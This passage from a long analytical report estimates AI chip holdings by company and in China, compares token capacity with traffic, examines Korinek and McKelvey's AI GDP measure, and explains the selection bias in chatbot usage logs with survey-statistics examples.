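| Growth during 2025 | 4.5-fold | 3.2-fold |

The two estimates for the end of 2025 differ by only 6 percent. For a year earlier, the spending-based estimate is 32 percent higher, which is within the stated uncertainty but makes a large difference to how fast OpenAI appears to have grown. A constant correction can't reconcile the two methods, because the spending-based estimate is the higher one for the end of 2024 and the lower one for the end of 2025. The growth curve is the most likely cause of the mismatch.

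A precision-weighted average of the two estimates would be about 1.7 million for the end of 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.4 to 2.1 million, narrower than the interval from either estimate alone. Epoch AI uses the power-based estimate instead, because OpenAI published its own power capacity and the spending-based estimate needs more assumptions.

The narrower interval would be justified only if the two estimates had independent errors. Their errors are mostly independent, since one estimate depends on gigawatts and Nvidia's mix of chips and the other on dollars and rental prices. But both probably leave out the chips that Microsoft runs to sell OpenAI's models to its own customers, which could add as much as 25 percent, and the agreement between the estimates is no evidence about the number of those chips.

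### Anthropic's missing money

Anthropic's power and spending figures are much less consistent with each other. OpenAI told investors in a memo that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, about 75 percent of OpenAI's own. Yet Anthropic's reported cloud bill for the year was $6.8 billion, 42 percent of OpenAI's.

Epoch AI lists several possible explanations. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, so it counts fully in December's gigawatts but barely in the annual bill. Many of its chips are Amazon's Trainium and Google's TPUs, which may be cheaper or do less computing per watt. The memo and the bill may also follow different accounting rules.

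Differences in chip efficiency can't explain much. A megawatt of Amazon's Trainium2 chips provides about 750 H100e, compared with about 980 for Nvidia chips and TPUs. After adjusting for this, Anthropic still has 1.19 million H100e (0.84 to 1.72 million), or 68 percent of OpenAI's total.

Late growth is a better candidate. Press reports put Anthropic's spending on computing at about $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $6 billion in the second. The company's filing for its stock market listing supports these figures. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives $8.945 billion for the first half of the year, though the category may include more than cloud rent. The first-quarter figure is almost twice the quarterly average for 2025. But OpenAI's bill was also rising quickly (its president has testified that it would reach $50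 billion in 2026), so late growth closes the gap only if Anthropic's came later than OpenAI's.

Epoch's researchers also widen their range because the gigawatt figure comes from a competitor. If OpenAI skewed the figure, it presumably understated it, since a company has little reason to exaggerate a rival's capacity to its own investors. The real gap would then be larger.

As a third source, Epoch estimates that Amazon's campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, held about 470,000 H100e at the end of 2025, and that a site in Mississippi, probably also for Anthropic, held another 200,000. If the spending ratio reflected computing capacity, Anthropic would have had 42 percent of the 1.64 million H100e estimated for OpenAI from spending, or about 690,000. The two sites alone would account for nearly all of that, leaving almost nothing for the Nvidia chips and TPUs that Anthropic also rents. The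 power figure is therefore probably closer to the truth, which would mean Anthropic got its computing cheaply, late, or both.

### Which estimates share a figure

A quick way to test whether two estimates are independent is to change one input and see whether both change. If H100s had sold for 10 percent less than Epoch's researchers assume, their count of H100s would rise by 11 percent, as would their count of the H100s that Google and Meta own, because they calculate those holdings as shares of Nvidia's sales. Their estimate of the wafers used would also rise. Their estimate of OpenAI's computing power would hardly change, because the price affects only the assumed mix of chips. Their estimate for SpaceX would not change at all, because it rests mostly on what the company has said about two data centres.

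| AI developer | H100e at the end of 2025, in millions (90% interval) | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | Its own power disclosure |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | Google's chips × an estimated share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) | A rival's memo |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) | Meta's chips × an estimated share |
| SpaceXAI | 0.64 (0.59–0.79) | Chip counts for two data centres |

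Google's statement that about half of its machine-learning capacity served its cloud business in 2025 helps a little in estimating DeepMind's share. Epoch AI calls its own split for Meta "vibe-sy". The medians add up to about 6.1 million, or 38 percent of the world's running chips if installation takes three months and about half if it takes six.

Epoch draws on SemiAnalysis's numbers to estimate chip prices, the discount that the biggest buyers get, the hourly rents that Meta pays, and how Google and Meta divide their chips. The check on TSMC's wafers also comes from SemiAnalysis. When the two organisations agree, they may therefore be relying on the same information.

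When one dataset feeds another, it also passes on its mistakes. In April 2026, Epoch AI (2026) corrected its figures for chip owners. It had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "Other" category, which inflated the total by around 1 million H100e, or 5 percent. The correction brought the owners' total in line with the sales total. Comparing totals that should match is a good way to catch this kind of error, but it would not catch a wrong chip price, which would raise both.

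### Chips in China

China is the hardest case, because some of the chips got there illegally and others never went there at all. ChinaTalk adds up four categories:

| How China has access | H100e (median) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from abroad | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Made in China | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Rented in data centres abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
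| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The rented chips are in other countries and already count towards someone else's holdings, so the total can't be compared directly with American ownership figures. A ChinaTalk colleague also estimated the total from the demand side, based on how much computing China's models would need for training and use. He too arrived at roughly 2.8 million, and the two compared results only after they had finished. Working independently is the right approach, although with ranges this wide such a close match must be partly luck.

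A reader's comment under the article mentions a Chinese official's speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. (A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second.) That is about 800,000 H100e if these are 8-bit operations, or 1.6 million if they are 16-bit operations, which an H100 performs at half the speed. ChinaTalk's categories for chips inside China add up to 1.8 million, so the two sources roughly agree only if the speech counted 16-bit operations.

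For smuggling, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses two routes. One follows chips out of legitimate supply chains. Indictments and press investigations allege that almost 300,000 H100e went missing or to China by the end of 2025, and just two cases, involving the server maker Supermicro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, make up about nine-tenths of that. Most of the allegations have yet to be proven in court. The arithmetic is

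smuggled chips = alleged chips × share that reached China ÷ detection rate

The detection rate is a kind of reporting rate, and nobody has measured it. Epoch uses a range of 10 to 80 percent, with a median of 25 percent chosen partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. The known cases are multiplied by 1.25 if the rate is 80 percent and by 10 if it is 10 percent.

The other route starts from journalists' counts of sellers in the Chinese grey market. It multiplies the number of sellers (38 to 150 in 2024) by the chips each sells in a year (204 to 12,000), then adds an allowance for deals that bypass the market. The diversion route gives a median of 530,000 H100e (180,000 to 1.6 million), and the resale route gives 700,000 (230,000 to 2.3 million). Epoch AI combines them by averaging random draws from the two distributions, which gives 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million). Averaging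 draws from skewed distributions pushes the median up. Multiplying the distributions, as in a Bayesian update, gives something closer to 600,000, but the difference is unimportant given a range this wide.

The resale route also relies on an earlier estimate. It takes its ranges for sellers and volumes from Grunewald and Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, who put the number at 140,000 chips for 2024, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. ChinaTalk extended the same 2024 estimate to 2025. So when these estimates fall within one another's ranges, much of that agreement comes from their shared source. The diversion cases are the main separate evidence, and a single case can shift an estimate substantially. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after the Supermicro indictment.

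Figures like these are repeated without their ranges. The "over 450,000" chips that Tavenner mentions could be ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000 H100e or Epoch's estimate of 466,000 chips, which use different units. Both estimates have ranges from about 200,000 to more than a million.

### What the law requires

As of early December 2026, no US law in force requires anyone to register AI chips or verify their location. The closest thing to a reporting duty comes from securities law. Nvidia's revenue, CoreWeave's chip count and Anthropic's first-half expenses all come from documents that companies file because they sell shares to the public or plan to.

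The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) would go further. As introduced, it gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location checks on exported chips. The version a House committee passed in March 2026 allows a year (Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The final text of the defence bill that may include the act was due in December. The Semiconductor Industry Association calls the requirements potentially infeasible, but Representative Bill Foster, one of the act's sponsors, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America.

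The effect on public estimates would depend on which kind of check the department chose. The bill would accept company attestations, inspections or pings, in which a chip answers a signal from a server at a known place and the delay shows roughly how far away the chip is. An attestation adds little to what companies already say. Rehman, who has no legal training but quotes the text, notes that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections, and an owner who knows the date can move chips beforehand. *Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, favours pings backed by inspections, with one body responsible for knowing where each chip should be. It also warns that such systems have significant shortcomings.

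Even a good system would cover only exported chips, so it could not produce a world total. It would mainly help the smuggling estimates. If the department published how many exported chips had stopped responding, researchers could calculate the missing share directly instead of borrowing a detection rate from tax evasion. The parts of the bill that Rehman quotes do not require the department to publish that number. The federal survey of data centres proposed in November would help estimates based on power use by supplying official megawatt figures for American sites.

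Location checks would also not detect renting. Under current rules, a Chinese company may generally rent advanced chips in Malaysia, and those chips would pass the check because they are where they should be. Renting is ChinaTalk's largest category, and measuring it would require making cloud companies identify their customers. The Biden administration proposed such a rule in January 2024, but the Commerce Department had not put it into force by the spring of 2026. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their computing serves firms headquartered in China, and none would say.

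## From chips to tokens to economic output

Economists can't do much with a count of chips until they convert it into an amount of work or money. Researchers have published estimates of the work, as the number of tokens the chips could produce, and of the money, as what the chips' time would cost to rent.

### How many tokens the chips could produce

The calculation in Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) covers Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which made up about 40 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. It assumes that all 3.4 million of them run only Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Kimi K2.6 was the most capable open model on Epoch's index in May 2026.

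Answering a request has two stages. The chips first read the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. They then write the answer one token at a time, and for every token they must fetch the model's parameters, plus stored notes on the conversation so far, from memory. Epoch's researchers assume that

time for a stage = the longer of (time to calculate, time to move data)

For a rack of 72 GB200 chips serving B users at once, each with an 8,000-token prompt and a 1,000-token answer, this gives

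reading the prompts = 1.0 × B milliseconds (arithmetic is the bottleneck)

writing the answers = 868 + 0.5 × B milliseconds (memory is the bottleneck)

Loading the parameters a thousand times takes 868 milliseconds whether the rack serves one user or 800, so it is more efficient to serve many people together. Providers also overlap the stages, using the idle arithmetic units to start on the next batch of prompts while the memory is busy with one batch of answers. Each extra user adds to the rack's output up to about 870 users. Beyond that, arithmetic is the limit, and a bigger batch only slows everyone down.

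In theory, a rack could generate over 600,000 tokens a second. Epoch's researchers compared the theory with 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, which has the same core design. The runs come from InferenceX, an open benchmark of chips and serving software that is independent of the vendors, according to SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX*. In the best fit, the chips reached 65 percent of their rated arithmetic speed and 30 percent of their rated memory speed, with a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per token. This reduces a rack's output to 400,000 tokens a second. At that rate, the 27,000 GB200 racks would produce about 11 billion tokens a second, and the faster GB300 racks would bring the total to roughly 20 billion.

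The calibration is weaker than one might expect from 111 runs. Before the correction, the theory overestimated the test results by a factor of five on average. It was more accurate on high-output runs, but the largest Kimi tests used systems much smaller than a 72-chip rack, so the headline figure is an extrapolation beyond the data.

The estimate of 20 billion output tokens a second also assumes short prompts. Longer prompts take more computation to process, and the chips must load more stored data from memory for each output token. Capacity falls to 6 billion output tokens a second with 25,000-token prompts, which are typical of coding agents, and to 500 million with 128,000-token prompts.

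### Setting capacity against traffic

The best public figure for actual traffic comes from Google's chief executive, who said in *I/O 2026* that the company was processing over 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month in May (Pichai, 2026).

3.2 quadrillion ÷ 2.6 million seconds in a month = 1.2 billion tokens per second

Epoch uses an estimate of 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter for all providers together, from the technology newsletter Exponential View. A quarter has about 7.9 million seconds, so this is about 5.1 billion tokens a second.

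These can't go straight into a comparison with 500 million or 20 billion, because the capacity figures count only the tokens that a model writes. Google's figure very likely includes the tokens it reads as well. At 8,000 tokens in for every 1,000 out, only one token in nine is output, so Google's 1.2 billion becomes about 130 million. Epoch makes this conversion for Google but sets the worldwide 5 billion directly against output capacity, and concludes that the chips could cope with short and medium prompts. If the worldwide count includes input too, they could cope with long ones as well:

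| Tokens in and out per request | Capacity, output tokens per second | Worldwide traffic, output tokens per second | Traffic as share of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 | 20 billion | 560 million | 3% |
| 25,000 and 1,000 | 6 billion | 195 million | 3% |
| 128,000 and 1,000 | 500 million | 39 million | 8% |

Much of the 40-fold range in capacity comes from the choice of unit. Counting input and output tokens together puts the three capacities at 180 billion, 156 billion and 65 billion tokens a second, which is less than a threefold range.

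The estimate shows that the chips in place at the end of 2025 could have produced the traffic of early 2026, with a lot to spare, if a model the size of Kimi K2.6 had handled all of it. It can't show that the spare capacity existed, because nobody outside the companies knows how big their models are. Epoch's researchers guess that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, at 7.5 times Kimi's price and with a 50 percent margin, is significantly larger. Taken literally, those numbers would make it almost four times as expensive to run and raise the shares in the last column to between 10 and 30 percent. Training also takes some of the chips. Even an analyst who knew the exact number of chips and tokens could calculate only the product of the share of chips serving users and the tokens each of those chips produces, not either one separately. This uncertainty also explains why Epoch's estimate of how many AI agents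 could soon exist reaches nearly 2 billion only at its upper bound, which assumes that the agents run on cheap models (Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

Epoch models each request as a single question and answer, but a coding agent goes back and forth many times over the same text, and the chips can reuse stored results instead of processing it all again. Traffic counts may therefore include many input tokens that take little compute to process. But SemiAnalysis reports that keeping these results strains the chips' fast memory and forces providers to move some of them to slower storage.

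### Is demand outrunning supply?

Epoch's researchers thought a shortage was likely, partly because of how many tokens software engineers might use. Some Apple engineers could reportedly spend up to $300 a day on tokens, which would buy about 25 million output tokens at Kimi's prices. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, which Epoch converts to about 1 million output tokens per person per day. If the 47 percent of the world's 30 million software engineers who use AI daily each used 1 million to 25 million output tokens a day, they would need 200 million to 4 billion a second in total.

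The top of that range assumes that everyone reaches Apple's spending limit. The comparison with capacity should also use the same prompt length for demand and supply. Epoch warns that Blackwell chips would struggle with this demand at 128,000 tokens per prompt, but the conversion for Meta assumed 25,000. With the longer prompts, the same 60 trillion tokens contain far less output, and the Meta-based figure drops to about 30 million output tokens a second. That is well within the 500 million available, so only spending at Apple's limit could use all the capacity.

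The other reason was growth, which Epoch put at around tenfold a year for tokens processed and 3.4-fold for capacity, for a fixed model. Google's monthly traffic has grown less steadily, rising about 50-fold in the year to May 2025 and sevenfold in the year after. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that by October Google's API, the service through which other companies' software uses its models, was processing nearly 32 billion tokens a minute, up 40 percent in three months. At that rate, it would grow slightly less than fourfold in a year. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced an index that accounts for memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic, and by that index capacity for agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year. On these later numbers, supply seems to be keeping up with demand.

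However, traffic is a poor proxy for demand during a shortage. If Google's chips were fully used, it would serve fewer tokens than its customers wanted, and its traffic would grow only as fast as its chip capacity. Prices and rationing would be better evidence. Epoch mentions that Anthropic has cut users' quotas at peak hours, which suggests some capacity was tight.

### From electricity to a sum of money

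A token in a search summary counts the same as a token in a legal contract, so adding up tokens doesn't measure economic output. Economists would normally get that measure from the national accounts, which the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) compiles for the US. But the US accounts have no line for AI, as BEA's Highfill and Samuels (2026) confirm in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*. Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2026) write in a BEA policy brief that much of the research on AI's economic impact concerns its use, and that little is known about its production.

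In *Measuring the AI Economy*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) try to fill the gap for the United States. McKelvey works at the Bank of Canada, which published it as a staff working paper. Korinek is a professor at the University of Virginia and also works at the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, though he wrote the paper in his academic and think-tank roles. AI companies have an interest in large growth figures, so it helps that readers can redo most of the arithmetic.

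They start with SemiAnalysis's projections of how much electricity data centres use. Epoch's data on which chips are installed, and how much power each type draws, turn the electricity into hours of chip time. Each hour is then worth what it would cost to rent:

hours of a chip type = electricity going to that type ÷ power draw per chip

rental value = sum over chip types of (hours × hourly rent)

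| Year | Rental value | Computing, H100e |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $36.9 billion | 1.09 million |
| 2024 | $90.5 billion | 3.41 million |
| 2025 | $219.2 billion | 10.7 million |

This is an imputed value, like the rent that national accountants assign to people who own their homes. Google pays no rent on its own chips, but the estimate still includes the value of their use. For each chip type, the economists take the lowest contract rate they can find and apply it to all three years. If rents for older chips fell over the period, the true value grew more slowly than the table shows.

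As a check, they also added up Epoch's chip sales and valued that stock instead. They report that the two methods agree once they allow for the fact that chip sales are worldwide. But according to a footnote, spending under the chip-sales method rises 291 percent in 2024 and 166 percent in 2025, compared with 145 and 142 percent under the power-based method. Over two years, that is a tenfold rise compared with a sixfold one. The two methods can't match in every year unless the American share of the world's chips fell sharply.

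The physical quantities also seem hard to reconcile. Epoch's sales figures imply that 12 to 16 million H100e were running worldwide at the end of 2025. If the stock tripled during the year, the average was between 7 and 10 million. Korinek and McKelvey have 10.7 million in the United States alone. If that is an annual average, as one would expect in a table of annual production, it exceeds the worldwide average implied by Epoch's data. One possible explanation is the electricity series, which SemiAnalysis published in 2024, so its 2025 figure was a forecast.

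### How spending growth of 142 percent becomes 2,271 percent

The next step is to estimate how much more AI a dollar buys each year. The answer differs between running models for users and training new ones, so the economists need to know how chip time is split between the two. Almost no data exist on this, so they assume an even split, based on anecdotes.

The price index for serving users is based on prices from OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to many companies' models. It groups models into tiers by benchmark score and tracks the monthly change in the price of the cheapest model in each tier. A new top tier enters only in the month after it appears, so its arrival doesn't distort the index. The price per token at a given score fell about 97 percent a year, so each year a dollar bought 35 times as many tokens. But models' answers to benchmark questions also grew longer, by a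 factor of 2.2 a year. Dividing 35 by 2.2 shows that a dollar bought about 16 times as many answers each year, which means the price per answer fell about 94 percent a year.

For training, they rely on an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance falls by about two-thirds each year. Here they multiply by the growth in physical computing instead of the growth in dollars. For 2025 their published growth rates come out of this sum:

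serving users: 2.42 (growth in spending) × 15.9 = 38.5

training: 3.14 (growth in physical computing) × 2.83 = 8.9

all AI production: (0.5 × 38.5) + (0.5 × 8.9) = 23.7 times the year before, a rise of 2,271 percent

Only the 2.42 and the 3.14 come from measuring hardware. Most of the growth comes from the price index and the assumed split, and both are easy to vary.

Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, found that the cost of a given level of performance on five benchmarks has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. That is close to 16, but only weak confirmation, because the method is similar. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, looked for the cheapest way to reach each score at each date. This method assumes that buyers switch to the cheapest adequate model as soon as it appears.

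Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, got a very different result from the posted prices of 3,208 models at 86 providers. Adjusted for quality, prices fell by 0.73 log points a year, so a dollar bought about twice as much as a year earlier. When Zhu followed each model from month to month, as statistical agencies do for software, prices fell by only 0.10 log points a year. The price per completed task stopped falling, because newer models use so many more tokens to reason through a problem.

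The table applies each of these to 2025 and varies the share of computing that serves users. Zhu's prices cover 2025 and 2026, so they match that year only roughly.

| A dollar of AI service buys, each year | Growth if 25% serves users | If 50% | If 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 times as much (Korinek and McKelvey) | 1,530% | 2,270% | 3,010% |
| 13 times as much (Roodman) | 1,350% | 1,920% | 2,480% |
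| 2.1 times as much (Zhu, adjusted for quality) | 690% | 600% | 500% |
| No more than before (Zhu, per completed task) | 630% | 470% | 300% |

In the lower half of the table, giving users a larger share of computing reduces growth, because training grows faster there. The training figure also depends on benchmarks. With computing split equally and no quality adjustment for either activity, growth in 2025 would be about 180 percent.

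Korinek and McKelvey argue that their central finding survives reasonable changes to the assumptions, and in a sense it does, because growth of 180 percent in a year is still extraordinary. But the estimate of more than 2,000 percent holds only if the price of AI fell as fast for actual buyers as it did for the most price-conscious user of OpenRouter.

Another reason for caution is that models sometimes see benchmark questions during training, which inflates their scores. When Zhu dropped the benchmarks flagged for this, the ranking of the models hardly changed, but the price index moved by 0.49 log points a year, enough to change measured output growth by a factor of 1.6. A price index depends on how far apart the models are, which a benchmark can measure badly even when it ranks them well.

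Some of the chips also do work that token prices don't cover. Epoch AI lists recommender systems, robotics, biology, and sound and image generation among the likely uses of computing outside the leading laboratories. The rental method counts at least some of those chips, and the index then treats their output as if it were chatbot text.

### AI GDP

Korinek and McKelvey use these estimates to build a measure they call AI GDP. It treats all data centres and AI laboratories as if they were together on one island, which imports electricity and human labour and exports AI services. The island's GDP is what it produces minus what it imports. Newly trained models count as investment, as research and development does in national accounts. Chips don't affect the total, because the island's investment in them equals its imports of them.

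| 2025 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Training | +109.6 |
| AI services sold | +164.4 |
| Data centre labour | −0.4 |
| Electricity | −11.9 |
| Labour to build and run the services | −11.0 |
| AI GDP | 250.7 |

The services figure is the rental value of the half of computing that serves users, multiplied by 1.5, a mark-up based on Epoch's data on AI companies' margins. The last labour figure is 10 percent of that same rental value, which the economists call a first pass. The total is about as large as the revenue of the US passenger airlines. It changes fairly little with the share of computing that serves users, since AI GDP would be $229 billion if the share were a quarter and $273 billion if it were three-quarters.

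The same series is hard to interpret once it is adjusted for quality. In 2023 dollars, AI GDP rises from $42 billion in 2023 to $31.2 trillion in 2025, which is more than all of US GDP in 2023. Use grew partly because the price collapsed, so valuing the 2025 quantity at 2023 prices gives a sum that buyers would never have paid.

The economists acknowledge that their adjustment measures benchmark performance and that its link to economic usefulness is uncertain, since people may use powerful models for simple jobs or for tasks where AI adds little. Timothy Taylor similarly argues on the blog Conversable Economist (2026) that such quality adjustments measure improvements in what producers make, but that buyers may stop caring about extra speed and power beyond some point.

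The estimate could also be too low, because most people use AI for free. Korinek and McKelvey start from electricity, so their total includes free answers as well as paid ones. But they value a free answer at the cost of the chip time plus a mark-up, and it could be worth much more to the person who asked.

The method also works only if AI companies' profit margins stay about the same, because it measures spending from the producers' side and prices from the buyers' side. If a provider halves its price by giving up profit, the index shows twice as much AI per dollar, although the chips are doing the same work as before. The economists cite evidence of modest, positive margins but admit they can see little of the companies' accounts.

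As an upper bound, they calculate that real US GDP growth would have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025 if every quality gain had passed straight into final goods and services. They don't believe this happened, and they don't claim that mismeasured AI changes the headline figures much today. They worry about a future in which AI replaces labour instead of assisting it, because the slow human part of the process would then no longer limit how much of the gain reaches the rest of the economy.

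## Usage logs and the people missing from them

Token counts measure how much AI people use, but not who they are or what they use it for. For that, researchers rely mostly on statistics that Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft publish from their usage logs. The logs cover far more people than any survey, but only each provider's customers, and they rarely record what a user does for a living.

### How a conversation becomes a statistic

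All three companies take a sample of conversations and have a language model match each one to an entry in O*NET, a US government database that lists the tasks of each occupation. Their methods differ in ways that Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, and Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *The Jagged Global Economy*, describe:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Microsoft |
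|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as one chat | A whole conversation | One user message, classified with the ten before it as context | A whole conversation |
| What it is matched to | An individual O*NET task | One of 332 broader activities | One or more of the 332 activities, splitting the weight equally |
| Country statistic | Claude use per 100,000 people of working age | Countries' rank by messages per person | Share of working-age people using any of several AI tools |

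Twenty ChatGPT messages about one paragraph count as 20 in OpenAI's figures, but the same exchange with Claude counts as one in Anthropic's. The country statistics also use different units. Murugan and colleagues compared them with an estimate of how much of each country's work AI could speed up. All three companies' statistics rise with that estimate, but a 0.10 increase in it goes with 12 times as much Claude use per person and with 19 percentage points more adoption in Microsoft's data. No formula converts one into the other. Low Claude use in a country might mean that people there prefer ChatGPT.

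Analysts assign each chat to the occupations that O*NET lists as doing the matched task. If a nurse asks a chatbot to fix a spreadsheet formula, the chat counts towards occupations that work with spreadsheets.

Outsiders can't rerun these calculations because the conversations are private. The nearest thing to a replication is *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (Somerstep, Guha and colleagues, 2026), which matched about 790,000 work-related chats from a public collection to O*NET tasks. Like Anthropic, it found heavy use in computing, finance and the arts, and little in law, but the arts came first in its data and computing in Anthropic's. It also found that 0.4 percent of occupations used AI for at least three-quarters of their tasks, compared with Anthropic's 4 percent. The gap is hard to interpret because the two studies had different users and matching methods.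 The public chats came from people who had accepted free access to ChatGPT.

### What a very large biased sample is worth

Even if the matching were perfect, the logs would still describe only one company's users. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, worked out exactly how much this matters. For any sample, however someone collected it,

error of the sample average = ρ × √((1 − f) ÷ f) × σ

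where f is the share of the population in the sample and σ is the standard deviation of the answer across the whole population. The remaining term, ρ, is the correlation, across the whole population, between being in the sample and the answer. It measures selection bias. Drawing people at random keeps ρ very close to zero, because nobody's chance of selection depends on their answer.

Suppose that a provider's logs cover 5 million of a country's 150 million workers, and that the correlation between being in the logs and using AI every day is 0.05. Then f is 1/30, (1 − f) ÷ f is 29, and the squared error is

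0.05² × 29 × σ² = 0.0725σ²

A random sample of n workers has an average squared error of about σ²/n. This equals the logs' squared error of 0.0725σ² when n = 1 ÷ 0.0725, or about 14. So the logs of 5 million workers give an estimate about as accurate as the answers of 14 workers picked at random.

Adding data helps little. With the same correlation, logs that covered 10 million workers would be as informative as a random sample of 29, and logs that covered half the workforce would be as informative as a random sample of 400.

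Correlations much smaller than 0.05 can cause large errors. In the earlier example of a company whose million customers overstated daily AI use by ten points, the correlation would be only 0.02 in a workforce of 150 million. For the 2016 US presidential election, Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it to a large survey. With that correlation, an estimate from 2.3 million people is about as accurate as one from 400 people chosen at random.

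The correlation also depends on the question. Everyone in a chatbot's logs uses AI, so if 40 percent of workers do, treating the logs as a sample of workers overestimates that share by 60 percentage points. Asking one random worker would give a smaller error on average. The same logs could be excellent for a question on which the provider's customers resemble everyone else.

Meng's formula can't correct an estimate by itself, because calculating ρ requires the true answer. The formula also assumes that the recorded answers are accurate, which is doubtful when a language model has guessed the task.

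### Two surveys that were sure of the wrong answer

The true number of people in the US vaccinated against COVID-19 was known, or nearly so, because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) collected counts of first doses from state and local offices. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, *Nature*) compared those counts with three surveys from the first five months of 2021.

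| Survey | Responses | Overestimate in mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | About 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | About 75,000 every two weeks | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | About 1,000 a week | 4 points |

The smallest survey was the most accurate. Its 95 percent interval contained the CDC's figure in 10 of 11 rounds, while Facebook's intervals were too narrow to see on a chart and far from that figure. In April, Facebook's estimate from 250,000 responses in a week was only as accurate as one from a random sample of fewer than ten people. The CDC's counts had errors too, but even if they were 5 percent off, Facebook's overestimate was at least 14 percentage points.

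Recruitment explains much of the difference. Delphi–Facebook invited active Facebook users, and the Census Bureau could invite only households for which it had an email address or mobile number, roughly 81 percent of the total. Ipsos recruited its panel by post and gave tablets and internet access to people who had none.

The usual remedy is to weight the answers, counting underrepresented groups more heavily. The Facebook survey did this for age and gender but not for education, which left people without a college degree almost 20 points short of their share of the population. The Census survey also weighted by education and race, but it still overestimated vaccination by more than ten points in late May. People who answered it apparently differed from others of the same age, race and education in some way that also affected whether they got vaccinated.

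The errors also grew, from a few points in January to the figures in the table. The trend was therefore wrong as well as the level, and subtracting January's error from May's estimate would have fixed very little. The same thing happened in India. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compares a Facebook-based survey, which typically sampled 25,000 people, with a designed survey of 2,700. On average, the Facebook-based survey was 37 points too high and the designed survey was 14 points too high.

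Nobody keeps an official count of what workers do with AI, so errors like these in usage logs could go unnoticed.

### Using a small random survey to correct a large biased source

A small random sample can also be used to measure the bias in a large one, which makes the large one usable. *Improving local prevalence estimates of SARS-CoV-2 infections using a causal debiasing framework* (Nicholson, Lehmann and colleagues, 2021) did this for COVID-19 in England, using the REACT study to measure the bias in the government's testing data. The government's programme had plenty of data for every local area, but it mostly tested people with symptoms or known contact with an infected person, so the share of positive tests was far higher than the share of people infected. REACT tested people at random, whether or not they felt ill, but had only a few hundred results for many areas.

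Their model includes a bias parameter

δ = log(odds of being tested if infected ÷ odds of being tested if not infected)

When the programme tests only a small share of the population, this gives approximately

odds that a person is infected = odds that a test is positive ÷ e^δ

For example, if δ is 3, infected people have about 20 times the odds of being tested. If 20 percent of an area's tests are positive, the odds are 0.25, and dividing by 20 gives odds of 0.0125. So about 1.2 percent of people are infected.

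The team estimated δ for each of nine regions by comparing the programme's results with REACT's, and let it change gradually over time. They then applied each region's δ to the test counts of the local areas within it. The corrected figures agreed with seven months of REACT data that the team had held back. They were also more precise than REACT's own local figures. *Integrating wastewater and randomised prevalence survey data for national COVID surveillance* later used these estimates as its measure of local infection.

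The method must assume that δ is approximately the same in every local area of a region. Unlike the Dutch whooping cough study, it doesn't have to assume that the bias stays constant over time.

The equivalent for AI would be a benchmark survey that asks a random sample of workers which AI products they use and for what. Comparing the survey with a provider's logs for broad groups of workers would give a δ for each group, which analysts could apply to the detailed weekly logs. The survey and the classifier that labels chats would have to use the same definition of a task. This condition is harder to meet than it was for COVID-19, where both sources counted positive swabs of the same kind.

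### Reweighting the logs to match the workforce

Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, tried a simpler repair that needs no new survey. For each occupation they calculate

ψ = the occupation's share of a platform's conversations ÷ its share of employment

An occupation with a ψ above 1 is overrepresented in the logs. These are some of the ratios for Anthropic's February 2026 data, where "enterprise" means traffic from companies that connect their own software to Claude:

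| Occupation group | Share of US employment | Share of consumer chats (ψ) | Share of enterprise traffic (ψ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 3.4% | 32.3% (9.5) | 51.7% (15.2) |
| Arts, design, media | 1.4% | 10.4% (7.4) | 5.2% (3.7) |
| Education and library | 5.8% | 13.5% (2.3) | 3.1% (0.5) |
| Office and administrative | 11.8% | 9.4% (0.8) | 17.6% (1.5) |
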